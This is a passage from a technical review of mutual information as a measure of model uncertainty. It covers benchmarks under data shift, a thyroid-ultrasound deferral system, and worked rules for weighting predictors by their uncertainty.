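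de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to this use of correlation. If noisy images really are also the unfamiliar ones, two perfect estimates will be correlated. Their alternative is to change one kind of uncertainty at a time:

1. Train on between 1% and 100% of the data. MI should rise as the error does, and expected entropy should stay the same.
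2. Give between 0% and 100% of the training examples random labels. Expected entropy should rise with the error, and MI should stay the same.

The table shows their results for a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, as absolute correlations with the network's error.

| What changed | MI | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.97 (should be 1) | 0.95 (should be 0) |
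| Label noise | 0.02 (should be 0) | 1.00 (should be 1) |

MI passes both tests, which is the best direct evidence for Premise 3 so far. Expected entropy fails the first, so it isn't a clean measure of noise. The pairwise divergence between passes did much worse than MI on the second test, with a correlation of 0.69.

The split worked less well on CIFAR-10. With an ensemble trained from scratch, the correlation between MI and the error due to label noise was 0.31. When de Jong and colleagues instead fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the networks hardly disagreed, and both correlations that should be zero were at least 0.90. Mucsányi and colleagues also started from a pretrained network in their ImageNet experiments, which may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

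The newer benchmark uses averages over whole test sets, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the split is right for individual inputs, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. A correlation over a few settings is also insensitive to scale, so an MI a hundred times too small could get a perfect score.

Expected entropy fell with more training data in the experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, but usually rose in those by de Jong and colleagues. The likely reason is that de Jong and colleagues trained for more rounds on smaller datasets. Long training on a few examples tends to make networks overconfident, which lowers their expected entropy. If so, expected entropy, which is supposed to measure noise, depends on training time.

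### MI as a ranking score

Some researchers use MI without claiming that it cleanly separates noise from lack of knowledge. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a system that withholds automatic triage from images on which five networks disagree. The paper calls MI an "operational ensemble-disagreement score" and a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. The system only needs mistakes to be more common among images with high MI, which can be checked on labelled images without settling what MI measures.

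Jain and Bates similarly accept that the two kinds of uncertainty are often hard to separate, and give MI's practical success as one reason for using it. Alternatives to MI can have faults that it lacks. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that some equal MI plus the gap between two kinds of average prediction, and that this gap can grow even when the models are no more spread out.

A ranking score still has to be tested on each task. In the genomics experiments by Saran and colleagues, the choice of formula had little effect, while the source of the passes had more. On handwritten digits, the images that two of their methods ranked as most uncertain overlapped more than chance would predict, but far from completely. When Mucsányi and colleagues used uncertainty to detect corrupted photographs, the best score for a given method was often not one based on disagreement.

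### What the objections leave for weighting

The split can be less clean for weighting predictors than for data collection, because an MI that picks up some noise may still rank the predictors correctly. The danger is a predictor that lacks knowledge but gives similar outputs on every pass, because its MI is then low and it gets too much weight.

MI can understate the lack of knowledge in a uniform belief. A predictor with such a belief can have an MI of 0.193, while one split evenly between two definite answers has 0.693. Both give an averaged prediction of 0.5, so shifting weight between them changes nothing. But if a third predictor gives the correct answer with confidence, the uniform predictor's low MI will leave it with too much weight.

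Young's collapse is the severe version. Suppose an ensemble has learned to return 0.5 in region B, and a second predictor, trained on data from region B, correctly returns 0.9. Both have an MI near zero, so weighting by MI gives them equal weight and the combined prediction is 0.7. Their total entropies differ, at 0.693 for the ensemble and 0.325 for the second predictor, but weighting by total entropy always favours the more confident predictor, even when it is wrong. Exact MI would have been enough to distinguish them here, since it is 0.368 for the ensemble.

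The objection that MI poorly predicts long-run learning matters much less for weighting predictors, because the weights depend on current errors. For the same reason, success in active learning doesn't show that MI will produce good weights.

The scale of MI is a harder problem because it can change with the size of the initial weights, the width of the network and the amount of averaging inside each member, none of which necessarily reflects a lack of knowledge. Comparing each predictor's MI with its usual level on familiar inputs would cancel a constant factor such as α², but it can't restore a signal that has collapsed on every input. Such a collapse is a particular concern for ensembles whose members all start from one pretrained model, a common way to reduce training, because their predictions may hardly differ.

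## How mutual information behaves when inputs drift

Premise 4, that disagreement rises where drift raises error, contains two claims. The first is that mutual information (MI) rises when inputs move away from the training data. The second is that it rises on the same inputs where errors become more common. A network's MI could rise on inputs it still classifies correctly, which would support the first claim but not the second.

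### Why passes should diverge on new inputs

Training forces passes to agree where there are data but constrains them much less elsewhere. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) illustrates this with a logistic regression on two input features, one of which hardly varies in training. The data can't separate that feature's effect from a constant offset, so many slopes fit equally well. Those slopes give different predictions when an input has a new value of the feature.

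Suppose the feature x is always 1 in training, and the data fit a raw score of 2, which gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.881. A pass with a raw score of 2 + b(x − 1) then fits equally well for any slope b. Two passes with slopes of 1 and −1 both return 0.881 at x = 1, so the MI is zero. At x = 3, their raw scores are 4 and 0, their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.5, and the MI is 0.180.

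Slavutsky and Blei object that a standard Bayesian network ignores how unusual a new input is, because its posterior over the weights doesn't change when the input arrives. The posterior is indeed fixed, but in the example a fixed set of slopes is enough to make the predictions diverge. The objection is stronger when something other than data has narrowed the range of slopes. Weight decay, for instance, favours small slopes, and passes with slopes near zero would all return about 0.881 for any moderate x. Slavutsky and Blei propose a prior that depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. They fit it on small random samples of the training data, which imitate possible shifts, and report better uncertainty estimates than existing methods under covariate shift.

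### Saturated outputs

A growing gap between raw scores doesn't always raise MI, because the softmax flattens out at high and low scores. The table continues the example with a second pair of passes, which have slopes of 1 and 3 and the same gap between raw scores as the first pair.

| Distance from x = 1 | Gap between raw scores | MI, slopes 1 and −1 | MI, slopes 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
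| 1 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.180 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.692 | below 0.00001 |

When the slopes have opposite signs, the passes' predicted probabilities approach 1 for different classes, and the MI approaches its maximum of 0.693. When both slopes are positive, the probabilities approach 1 for the same class, and the MI falls back towards zero.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that the uncertainty estimates of ReLU classifiers, including MI, converge to fixed values as a single input feature keeps increasing. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one, so the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the raw scores change at constant rates, the softmax saturates and the prediction converges to a fixed one. The proof assumes that every raw score responds to every feature in that region.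 Each dropout pass or ensemble member converges in the same way, so the entropy, the variance and the MI converge too. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) restates the theorem and draws the same conclusion for all methods that combine several ReLU classifiers.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem is weaker than that. It implies that MI stops changing, so MI can't be read as a measure of distance from the training data. The level at which it stops can still be high or low, depending on whether the passes settle on the same class. If four members of an ensemble settle on one class and the fifth on another, the MI stays at 0.500. The theorem also describes inputs infinitely far from the data, while a worn lens or an ageing sensor changes its readings by a limited amount.

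*Position* (2026) starts from a different limit, which is that the number of members caps how much an ensemble can disagree. It also concludes that MI doesn't reliably separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and recommends estimating how probable the input itself is under the training data. But the cap only matters when MI gets close to it, and for two classes, even two members are enough to reach the maximum possible MI of 0.693.

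### Shared features and shared errors

MI can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if the part of the network that varies between passes receives the same signal for both. In the dropout baseline of *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), the only dropout layer sits between an image network's 512 features and its final layer. If an unfamiliar image produces the same features as a familiar one, its 20 passes have exactly the same distribution as the familiar image's. This could easily happen, because training a classifier tends to remove details that don't help separate the training classes. A network trained on cats and dogs might give a fox much the same features as a dog.

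Some methods try to prevent this by keeping distant inputs apart in the feature space. Slavutsky and Blei mention two that put a Gaussian process on top of the features. SNGP constrains the network's weights, and DUE trains the features to preserve distances between inputs.

The members of a deep ensemble each learn their own features, but they can still make the same mistake. For numerical outputs, the average squared error of the passes splits exactly into two parts:

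average squared error of the passes = squared error of their mean + variance across passes.

The four passes estimated the distance to a car as 10, 10, 14 and 14 metres, which average 12. Their mean squared error is the squared error of that average plus the variance across passes. If the car is really 12 metres away, this is 0 + 4 = 4. If it is 20 metres away, it is 64 + 4 = 68. The variance is 4 in both cases, so it does not measure the error that the passes share.

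Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, expect such agreement from deep ensembles in some cases. ReLU networks extrapolate along straight lines beyond the data, so they disagree on an unfamiliar input only if their lines happen to differ. The study's results clearly show a shared error in decision trees, which predict a constant outside the training range. The models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested at 40%. Two tree-based methods both predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%, but the true average was 25.4. A deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5.

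These failures can occur without an attacker, but deliberately altered inputs can also distort uncertainty scores, as Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*.

### Why concept shift is invisible

After training, the stochastic passes depend only on the input, so concept shift doesn't change the distribution of MI if the input distribution stays the same. The error rate also depends on the labels, so it can still rise from 5% to 95%.

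Concept shift can reverse the relationship between MI and error. Suppose a randomly chosen mistake by a two-class predictor has a higher MI than a randomly chosen correct prediction 80% of the time. If the two labels then swap meanings, every mistake becomes correct and every correct prediction becomes a mistake. The figure drops to 20%, so MI now tends to be higher where the predictor is right. The same argument applies to entropy, maximum probability and distance from the training data. Only information about outcomes, such as a few new labels, can reveal the change.

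Lawal and colleagues include two shifts that come close to this in practice. In the first, models trained on turbofan engines with a failing compressor predicted the remaining life of engines that could also have a failing fan. In the second, models estimated carbon monoxide from a cheap street sensor, and were trained on data from before December 2004 and tested on later data. For each feature, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, but winter weather and sensor ageing changed how the readings related to carbon monoxide. A deep ensemble's 95% intervals contained the true value only 77–84% of the time in each month from December to March.

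They also tested a method that declines to answer when too few calibration examples resemble the new input. It declined 98% of the time on the five datasets whose test inputs lay outside the training range, but only 37% of the time on the engine dataset and 68% on the street-sensor dataset. In this benchmark, though, the shifts that were harder to detect were less harmful. Averaged over the 11 methods that always answer, 95% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time on these two datasets and 46% on the other five.

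### Whether MI rises on shifted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard benchmark for uncertainty under shift, though it did not measure MI. It compared deep ensembles, MC dropout, mean-field variational networks and ordinary networks on image, text and advertising data. It applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions were right) both fell as the distortions grew.

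Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy under shift and were the best calibrated when the shift was large. Most of the benefit came from the first five members. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't give the same benefit, so size alone didn't explain it. Temperature scaling, which rescales the raw scores to fit held-out data, was well calibrated on familiar images but became less so as the distortions grew. Ovadia and colleagues also took networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on a dataset with no digits. Most methods gave confident, low-entropy predictions, although no answer could be right. The study established that uncertainty often rises too little, but it measured entropy and confidence, so it provides little evidence about MI in particular.

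Uncertainty scores that don't measure disagreement can also rise under shift. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) uses the maximum probability of a single ordinary network as its baseline. This baseline's score for separating clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones rose from 56.4 at the mildest of five corruption levels to 75.0 at the most severe. Chance would be 50 with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images. So a single network can detect heavy corruption moderately well without MI, but it barely detects mild corruption.

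MI does seem to have an advantage when the new images show different kinds of objects. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) trained ensembles on CIFAR-100 and tested them on images from CIFAR-10, which has different classes. A deep ensemble's MI was 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar images. The new kind of ensemble proposed in the paper had lower MI values, but the ratio was 3.4. The paper describes MI as more informative than total entropy for this task.

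*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also reports better results for MI than for two other epistemic measures. With ImageNet as the familiar data and MC dropout generating the passes, MI scored 0.809 at detecting photographs of places, against 0.744 and 0.671 for the alternatives (1 is perfect). On photographs of house numbers, it scored 0.969, against 0.580 and 0.857. Total entropy and maximum probability weren't included, so these results don't show that MI beats those simpler scores.

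Results are more mixed for shifts in tabular data. To create a shift, Blørstad and colleagues found the two most influential numerical features in each dataset and removed from training any example in the top or bottom 2.5% of either one. The test set mixed those examples with about as many ordinary ones. The table shows the results for California housing, with root mean squared error measured on a rescaled target.

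| Method | Epistemic variance, familiar | Epistemic variance, shifted | Error, familiar | Error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | about 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | about 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MC dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | about 0.10 | 0.54 |

Within each row, variance and error rise together, as expected from Premise 4. But variance is misleading when used to compare the methods. On the shifted data, dropout's error was three times that of the deep ensemble, while its epistemic variance was less than half the ensemble's. A system that gave more weight to the method with lower variance would favour dropout, the worse predictor.

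Averaging may explain much of the mismatch. If the errors of the ten ensemble members were independent, the variance of their average would be a tenth of 0.386, or about 0.039, and the ensemble's actual squared error was about 0.032. Dropout's squared error was about 0.29, more than its epistemic variance, so its passes must have shared much of their error.

On a diabetes dataset, the same procedure changed neither the error nor the epistemic variance much, which also fits the premise. The classification results, which use MI, differ between datasets. In telling nasal from oral vowels, a deep ensemble's MI rose from 0.007 to 0.017 and dropout's from 0.022 to 0.034. In predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, the ensemble's MI rose only from 0.027 to 0.031 and dropout's stayed at 0.022. Total entropy fell on the income data, from 0.291 to 0.253 for the ensemble, probably because the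 predictions for people with extreme values were more confident. Blørstad and colleagues ranked predictions by total entropy or total standard deviation, never by MI alone, so their results don't show which score finds errors better.

### Whether errors are most common where MI is high

Not every shift in the inputs harms accuracy, and MI can sometimes reflect the difference. Slavutsky and Blei describe two logistic regressions that later receive inputs across the whole range. The first was trained only on data near the boundary between the classes, and it remains accurate because its estimate of the boundary is good. The second was trained only on data at the extremes, and it makes errors in the middle.

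A score based on distance from the training data would flag many inputs in both cases, but MI could do better. In the first case, the passes agree on the boundary and predict the same correct class with more confidence further out, so MI stays low. In the second, they can place the boundary anywhere in the gap, so MI is high where the errors are. Saturation helps here, provided the relation between input and class continues beyond the training data.

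Lawal and colleagues tested how well uncertainty follows error on seven engineering datasets, using 12 methods under no shift, soft shift and hard shift. Under soft shift, the test data overlapped the training data but were concentrated towards one end of a physical variable, such as air temperature. Under hard shift, the test data came from a range or regime that was absent or almost absent from training, such as ship speeds above any in the training set.

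Under hard shift, the median rank correlation across datasets between the width of the 95% interval and the absolute error was 0.65 for a deep ensemble of five networks. It was about 0.22 for two tree-based methods that model only noise, and practically zero for a method whose intervals all have the same width. The ensemble's interval widths therefore ranked its errors fairly well. But its intervals were too narrow under shift, and the share that contained the true value fell from 96% without shift to 91% under soft shift and 60% under hard shift.

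Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling could widen the intervals without changing the ranking, given labelled data from the new conditions. They did not test whether a scale fitted on the old data would work, and their tuning results are discouraging. Improvements found on the training range carried over to new data under soft shift (rank correlation 0.40) but not under hard shift (0.04).

The widths were also less useful for comparing different methods. Under hard shift, a Gaussian process had wider intervals on average than the deep ensemble (56% of the target's range against 41%) but a smaller typical error (21% against 36%). The housing data showed the same problem. The study's models predict numbers rather than classes, so it doesn't compare MI with entropy or maximum probability. Its interval widths also combine disagreement between members with predicted noise.

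Mosquera Rojas and colleagues made that comparison directly. They trained a network on 1,466 brain scans and tested it with 30 dropout passes on 236 scans from two other collections. The network outlined the tumour and predicted its grade and two genetic markers (IDH mutation and 1p/19q co-deletion). Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen success.

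| Task | Total entropy | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Tumour grade | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Tumour outline | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

MI did not beat total entropy on any task, and it was clearly weaker on two. The 1p/19q task had only about 24 errors, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals for MI (0.58 to 0.77) and total entropy (0.76 to 0.91) barely overlap. Dropout is probably not the only cause of MI's weaker results, because the epistemic scores of deep ensembles were also weaker and less consistent than total entropy at finding classification errors. The study reports no matching figures for familiar scans, so it doesn't show whether MI rose on the new collections.

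*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* found the same weakness on familiar data. It ranked 5,000 images from lowest to highest uncertainty, calculated the error rate among the images below each possible cut-off, and averaged those rates. Lower is better, and a random ranking would score about 0.112, the overall error rate. MI scored 0.045, the variance across the five networks 0.036, and maximum probability 0.031. MI was therefore far better than chance but worse than maximum probability, which does not require measuring disagreement between the networks.

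We should expect this if many errors come from ambiguous images. Suppose four passes all return 0.5 for one image, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for another. The first has an MI of zero and the second an MI of 0.035, so MI ranks the second as riskier. But if the averaged probabilities are accurate, the prediction is wrong half the time for the first image and only a quarter of the time for the second. Total entropy and maximum probability correctly rank the first as riskier.

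These tests are stricter than weighting requires, because noise affects every predictor alike. Weighting requires only that a predictor with a higher MI make more errors than the others on the same input. The tests don't measure this, because each ranks the errors of a single system.

### Deferring cases by MI under dataset shift

The five networks in the thyroid system all start from the same pretrained weights and estimate the probability that a nodule is malignant. If the MI is above a threshold or the probability is intermediate, the system refers the image to a radiologist. Otherwise it suggests a biopsy when the probability is high and no biopsy when it is low. The researchers chose the thresholds on held-out images to meet reliability targets, including that at least 95% of nodules recommended for biopsy should be malignant.

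On familiar images, with the MI threshold set to let 80% through, radiologists would have reviewed 31.1% of cases, and the system would have suggested no biopsy for 0.39% of the malignant nodules. Replacing MI with maximum probability gave a similar review rate, 32.3%, and reduced missed malignancies to 0.14%. The researchers kept MI as the main score because they wanted to study disagreement, not because it ranked errors best.

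They then applied the system unchanged to 614 images from another dataset, which differed in its source, its share of malignant nodules and how the nodules had been cropped. Accuracy fell from 89% to 67%. They used a stricter MI threshold for this test. Half of the familiar images had passed it, but only 126 of the new ones (20.5%) did. MI therefore rose along with the error rate, as Premise 4 requires, even though the networks shared a starting point.

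514 images (83.7%) went to review. The system suggested no biopsy for six nodules, all benign, but six cases are too few to establish safety. It recommended a biopsy for 94, of which 72 (76.6%) were malignant, well short of the 95% target. The looser threshold, which had let through 80% of familiar images, lowered the review rate to 63.0%, but only 62.4% of the 221 nodules recommended for biopsy were malignant.

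Part of that shortfall comes from label shift, which MI can't be expected to correct. Malignant nodules made up 71.5% of the first dataset and 38.4% of the second. If nothing else had changed, the looser policy's figure of about 95% would have fallen to about 83%. The remaining drop, from 83% to 62%, means the images with low MI also included more mistakes than before. The researchers did not compare MI with maximum probability on the second dataset, so it is unclear which would have deferred the right cases there.

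## Rules for turning uncertainty into weights

Premise 5 is that giving uncertain predictors less weight lowers the error of the combination. An exact result of this kind exists for numerical predictions and is much older than neural networks.

### Weights from known error variances

Suppose two predictors estimate the same number. Both are unbiased, meaning right on average, and their errors are uncorrelated, with variances s₁² and s₂². If the first has weight w and the second 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

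V(w) = w² s₁² + (1 − w)² s₂².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²) = (1/s₁²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

Each predictor's weight is proportional to one over its error variance, however many predictors there are. If two predictors have variances of 1 and 4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combination has an error variance of 0.8. Equal weights would give 1.25, which is worse than using the first predictor alone.

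Bates and Granger introduced this approach in 1969. Their paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts using weights based on past errors. The combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, describe variants that use only recent errors or give older ones less weight. These variants adapt when conditions change, but their weights are noisier, and they work poorly when conditions are stable.

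All these weights require known outcomes, which may arrive late or never once a system is in use. The main advantage of mutual information (MI) here is that it requires only the input.

### Correlation and bias

If the errors have correlation ρ, V(w) gains the term 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂, and the best weight becomes

w = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂).

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if ρ is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. For variances of 1 and 4, this limit is 0.5, at which the worse predictor gets no weight. When ρ is 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The second predictor tends to repeat the first one's errors on a larger scale, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the error. Keeping the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 would give an error variance of 1.31, again worse than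 the first predictor alone.

Networks trained on similar data probably have strongly correlated errors, but the usual uncertainty weights ignore this. Bates and Granger had already suggested ignoring correlations because they are hard to estimate, and Wang and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which doing so worked better.

Bias adds (w b₁ + (1 − w) b₂)² to the expected squared error, where b₁ and b₂ are the predictors' average errors. Suppose both predictors have a variance of 1, but the second is 3 too high on average. Inverse-variance weights are then equal and give an expected squared error of 2.75, while weights of 10/11 and 1/11 give 0.91. If both predictors are 3 too high, the bias is 3 for any weights that add up to one.

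MI can't reveal a bias that all the passes share, so it can be a proxy for error only if the two rise and fall together.

### How closely uncertainty must follow error

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, state a condition for weights that change with the input. The core of it takes one line. Let wₖ be the weight of predictor k and ℓₖ its log loss. Because −ln is convex, the log loss of a weighted average of probabilities is at most the weighted average of the separate losses. Averaged over inputs, this upper limit is

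Σ E[wₖ ℓₖ] = Σ E[wₖ] E[ℓₖ] + Σ Cov(wₖ, ℓₖ).

With fixed weights, the covariances are zero. Weights that vary around the same averages lower the limit if each predictor's weight tends to fall where its loss rises. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for two-class classifiers, with training losses in place of expected losses and extra terms for model complexity and sample size. The theorem therefore helps only if the uncertainty score correlates with the loss. The score they chose did not correlate well enough until they added a correction to the training.

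The theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't guarantee a lower error. The correlation also has to remain after the weights are normalised to sum to one, so only differences between predictors are useful. For example, if fog raises every predictor's MI and loss by the same amount, exponential weights don't change and the covariances are zero.

### The main rules

Let uₖ be the uncertainty of predictor k, such as its MI. In the first two rules, each predictor's weight is its value divided by the sum of the values over all predictors.

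**Inverse uncertainty** gives predictor k the weight 1/(uₖ + ε). The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all passes agree and the MI estimate is therefore zero. Halving MI roughly doubles the weight, whether MI falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.02 to 0.01, although the smaller fall may be only sampling noise. The system in *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2026) uses this rule for text, video and audio, with each modality's uncertainty trained to match its prediction loss.

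Under the **exponential rule**, exp(−λuₖ), the ratio of two predictors' weights depends on the difference between their uₖ values. Setting λ to 0 gives equal weights, and a larger λ favours the most stable predictors more strongly. In a two-class problem MI can't exceed ln 2, so with λ = 5, no predictor can have more than 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of another. Ong, Barucca and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models*, describe an earlier rule of this form and warn that a badly chosen constant can harm accuracy and calibration.

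*URMF* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in text and images, instead uses exp(1/(uₖ + ε)), where uₖ is a variance. Variances of 1 and 2 give weights in a ratio of 1.65 to 1, but variances of 0.1 and 0.2 give a ratio of 148 to 1. A change of units could therefore turn a mild preference into an almost exclusive one.

**Flattening** replaces each prediction with softmax(δ × raw scores), where δ is between 0 and 1, before the predictions are combined. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but with δ = 0.5 they give 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. At δ = 0 the prediction is uniform, so it can't change which class has the highest average, though it still pulls the average towards uniform. *UNO* (Tian, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) sets δ by how far a predictor's uncertainty exceeds its usual level on the training data.

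**A hard cut-off gives predictor k a weight of 0 if uₖ exceeds a threshold.** Near the threshold, a tiny change in MI can remove a predictor, and the system needs a fallback in case all of them are removed. *OmicSync* (2026), which groups locations in biological tissue, applies a cut-off to the weights instead. It computes weights for three sources in ten dropout passes and removes any source whose average weight is below 0.3. At least one source always remains because the three averages add up to one, but a source can be removed for being only slightly below an equal share of one third.

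A penalty rule subtracts λuₖ, a multiple of option k's uncertainty, from that option's score. A system can select the option with the highest penalised score, or act only if that score is positive. *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) uses a penalty to decide whether to replace fixed weights with a more flexible combination. The method measures the average improvement on 92 labelled examples, subtracts 2.42 standard errors, and switches only if the result is positive. If the average improvement were 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalised value would be −0.026, and the method would keep the fixed weights.

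### An example with three predictors

Three predictors classify an image and give its true class probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.05. Their MIs are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. Equal weights give the true class 0.533. With λ = 5, the exponential values are 0.905, 0.861 and 0.135, so the weights are 0.476, 0.453 and 0.071. The combined probability is

0.476 × 0.80 + 0.453 × 0.75 + 0.071 × 0.05 = 0.724.

The image must have at least three possible classes. With only two, an averaged prediction of 0.05 would limit the third predictor's MI to 0.199, and the combined probability could not exceed 0.650.

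Now suppose the third predictor is just as wrong but its passes agree, so its MI is 0.01. It gets the largest weight, 0.350, and the combined probability is 0.522, slightly worse than with equal weights. The table compares the rules in both cases. The cut-off and the flattening apply above an MI of 0.1, and the flattening makes the prediction uniform over three classes. The penalty rule selects the predictor with the highest top probability minus MI. For this rule, the table assumes that the stable third predictor gives a wrong class a probability of 0.95.

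| Rule | Third predictor unstable (MI 0.40) | Third predictor stable (MI 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | 0.724 | 0.522 |
| Exponential, λ = 50 | 0.781 | 0.411 |
| Inverse MI | 0.759 | 0.382 |
| Cut-off | 0.775 | 0.533 |
| Flattening, then equal weights | 0.628 | 0.533 |
| Penalty | 0.800 | 0.050 |

The exponential rule with λ = 5 gains a lot in the first case and loses little in the second. Measured by log loss, it beats equal weights if more than about 7% of the third predictor's failures are of the unstable kind. Inverse MI gains slightly more in the first case, but beats equal weights only if more than about 49% of those failures are unstable, because even the small difference between an MI of 0.01 and 0.03 changes its weights a lot. The cut-off looks safest here only because the threshold happens to separate the two cases. A full comparison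 would also include images on which the third predictor is unstable but right, where every rule except equal weights makes the combined prediction worse.

### Putting predictors on a common scale

An MI of 0.03 rarely means the same for every predictor, although the example assumes it does. MI also depends on the dropout rate and network width, as the one-weight example and Kirsch's experiments showed. If a higher dropout rate doubled a predictor's MI, the inverse rule would halve its weight relative to the others, even if the predictor had learned just as much. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) quotes a related objection to dropout rates set without reference to the training data.

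A partial remedy is to compare each predictor's MI with its own average on held-out data that resemble the training set. Suppose predictor A has an MI of 0.10 on a new input and B has 0.06. B gets more weight if the raw values are used. But if their held-out averages are 0.10 and 0.02, A is at its average and B is at three times its average, so A gets more weight after scaling.

There are several ways to scale. Dividing by the held-out average removes a constant factor. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation also removes a constant offset. *Hypergraph Learning for Identification of COVID-19 with CT Imaging* (2020) does this with dropout uncertainty, then converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

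U = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u − μ)/s)),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation over the whole dataset. For data that drift, μ and s should come from familiar inputs only. If they came from the drifted data, the average standardised value would be zero however much the MI had risen.

A third option is to replace each value with its percentile among the held-out values. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) does this to combine two different warning signals from an image classifier, and tunes their relative weight on clean validation images. Percentiles make any two scores comparable, but they stop rising once a value exceeds everything in the held-out set, so they can't distinguish moderate from severe drift.

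Dividing each predictor's MI by its usual level also removes differences between predictors that should affect the weights. A predictor trained on very little data may have high MI even on familiar inputs, and scaling hides this. The weights therefore have to reflect average accuracy in some other way. For example, each predictor can have a fixed weight based on its held-out errors, and scaled MI can raise or lower that weight for each input. This fits the condition in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, where the average weights stay fixed and only the variation around them has to follow the loss.

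### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have repeatedly found that a plain average does as well as more elaborate combinations, or better, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues cite a recent example from the M4 competition of 100,000 time series, in which an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series. Learned weights can still do well, since the second most accurate method overall predicted its weights from 42 features of each series.

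The usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. For two unbiased forecasts with best weight w*,

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² D,

where D is the variance of the difference between the forecasts. Equal weights therefore cost (0.5 − w*)² D more than the best weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that if an estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, its variance times D is added to the error. If the estimate is also right on average, equal weights win whenever its standard deviation is larger than the distance from w* to 0.5.

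Suppose two predictors have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the first predictor is 0.6, which gives an error variance of 0.600, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. If that weight is estimated with a standard deviation of 0.15, the error variance rises to 0.656. When the weight is estimated from n past normally distributed errors per predictor, its standard deviation is about 0.48/√n, so equal weights are better until there are roughly 23 past errors. With variances of 1 and 4, estimated weights are better after only a few. Equal weights are therefore most useful when the predictors are about equally good.

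The weights and the forecasts often come from the same data, and Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if every forecast is unbiased. Drift adds to the problem because past errors may reflect conditions that no longer hold. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists such changes among the likely causes of the puzzle.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes the usual explanation. It argues that estimating the weights adds almost no variability to measured performance in large samples, while fitting the forecasting models can add enough to hide even large effects of the weights. On this account, standard tests can't distinguish a weighted combination from a plain average. Under either explanation, a small measured gain from weighting is weak evidence that the weights are better.

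Equal weights can also be exactly optimal, for example when all predictors have the same error variance and all pairs have the same error correlation. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this kind of result to forecasts of whole distributions. It shows that if all forecasts perform equally well on average, the best constant weights maximise the expected disagreement between forecasts. Disagreement between predictors is therefore useful, because their errors partly cancel, even though disagreement between one predictor's stochastic passes lowers that predictor's weight.

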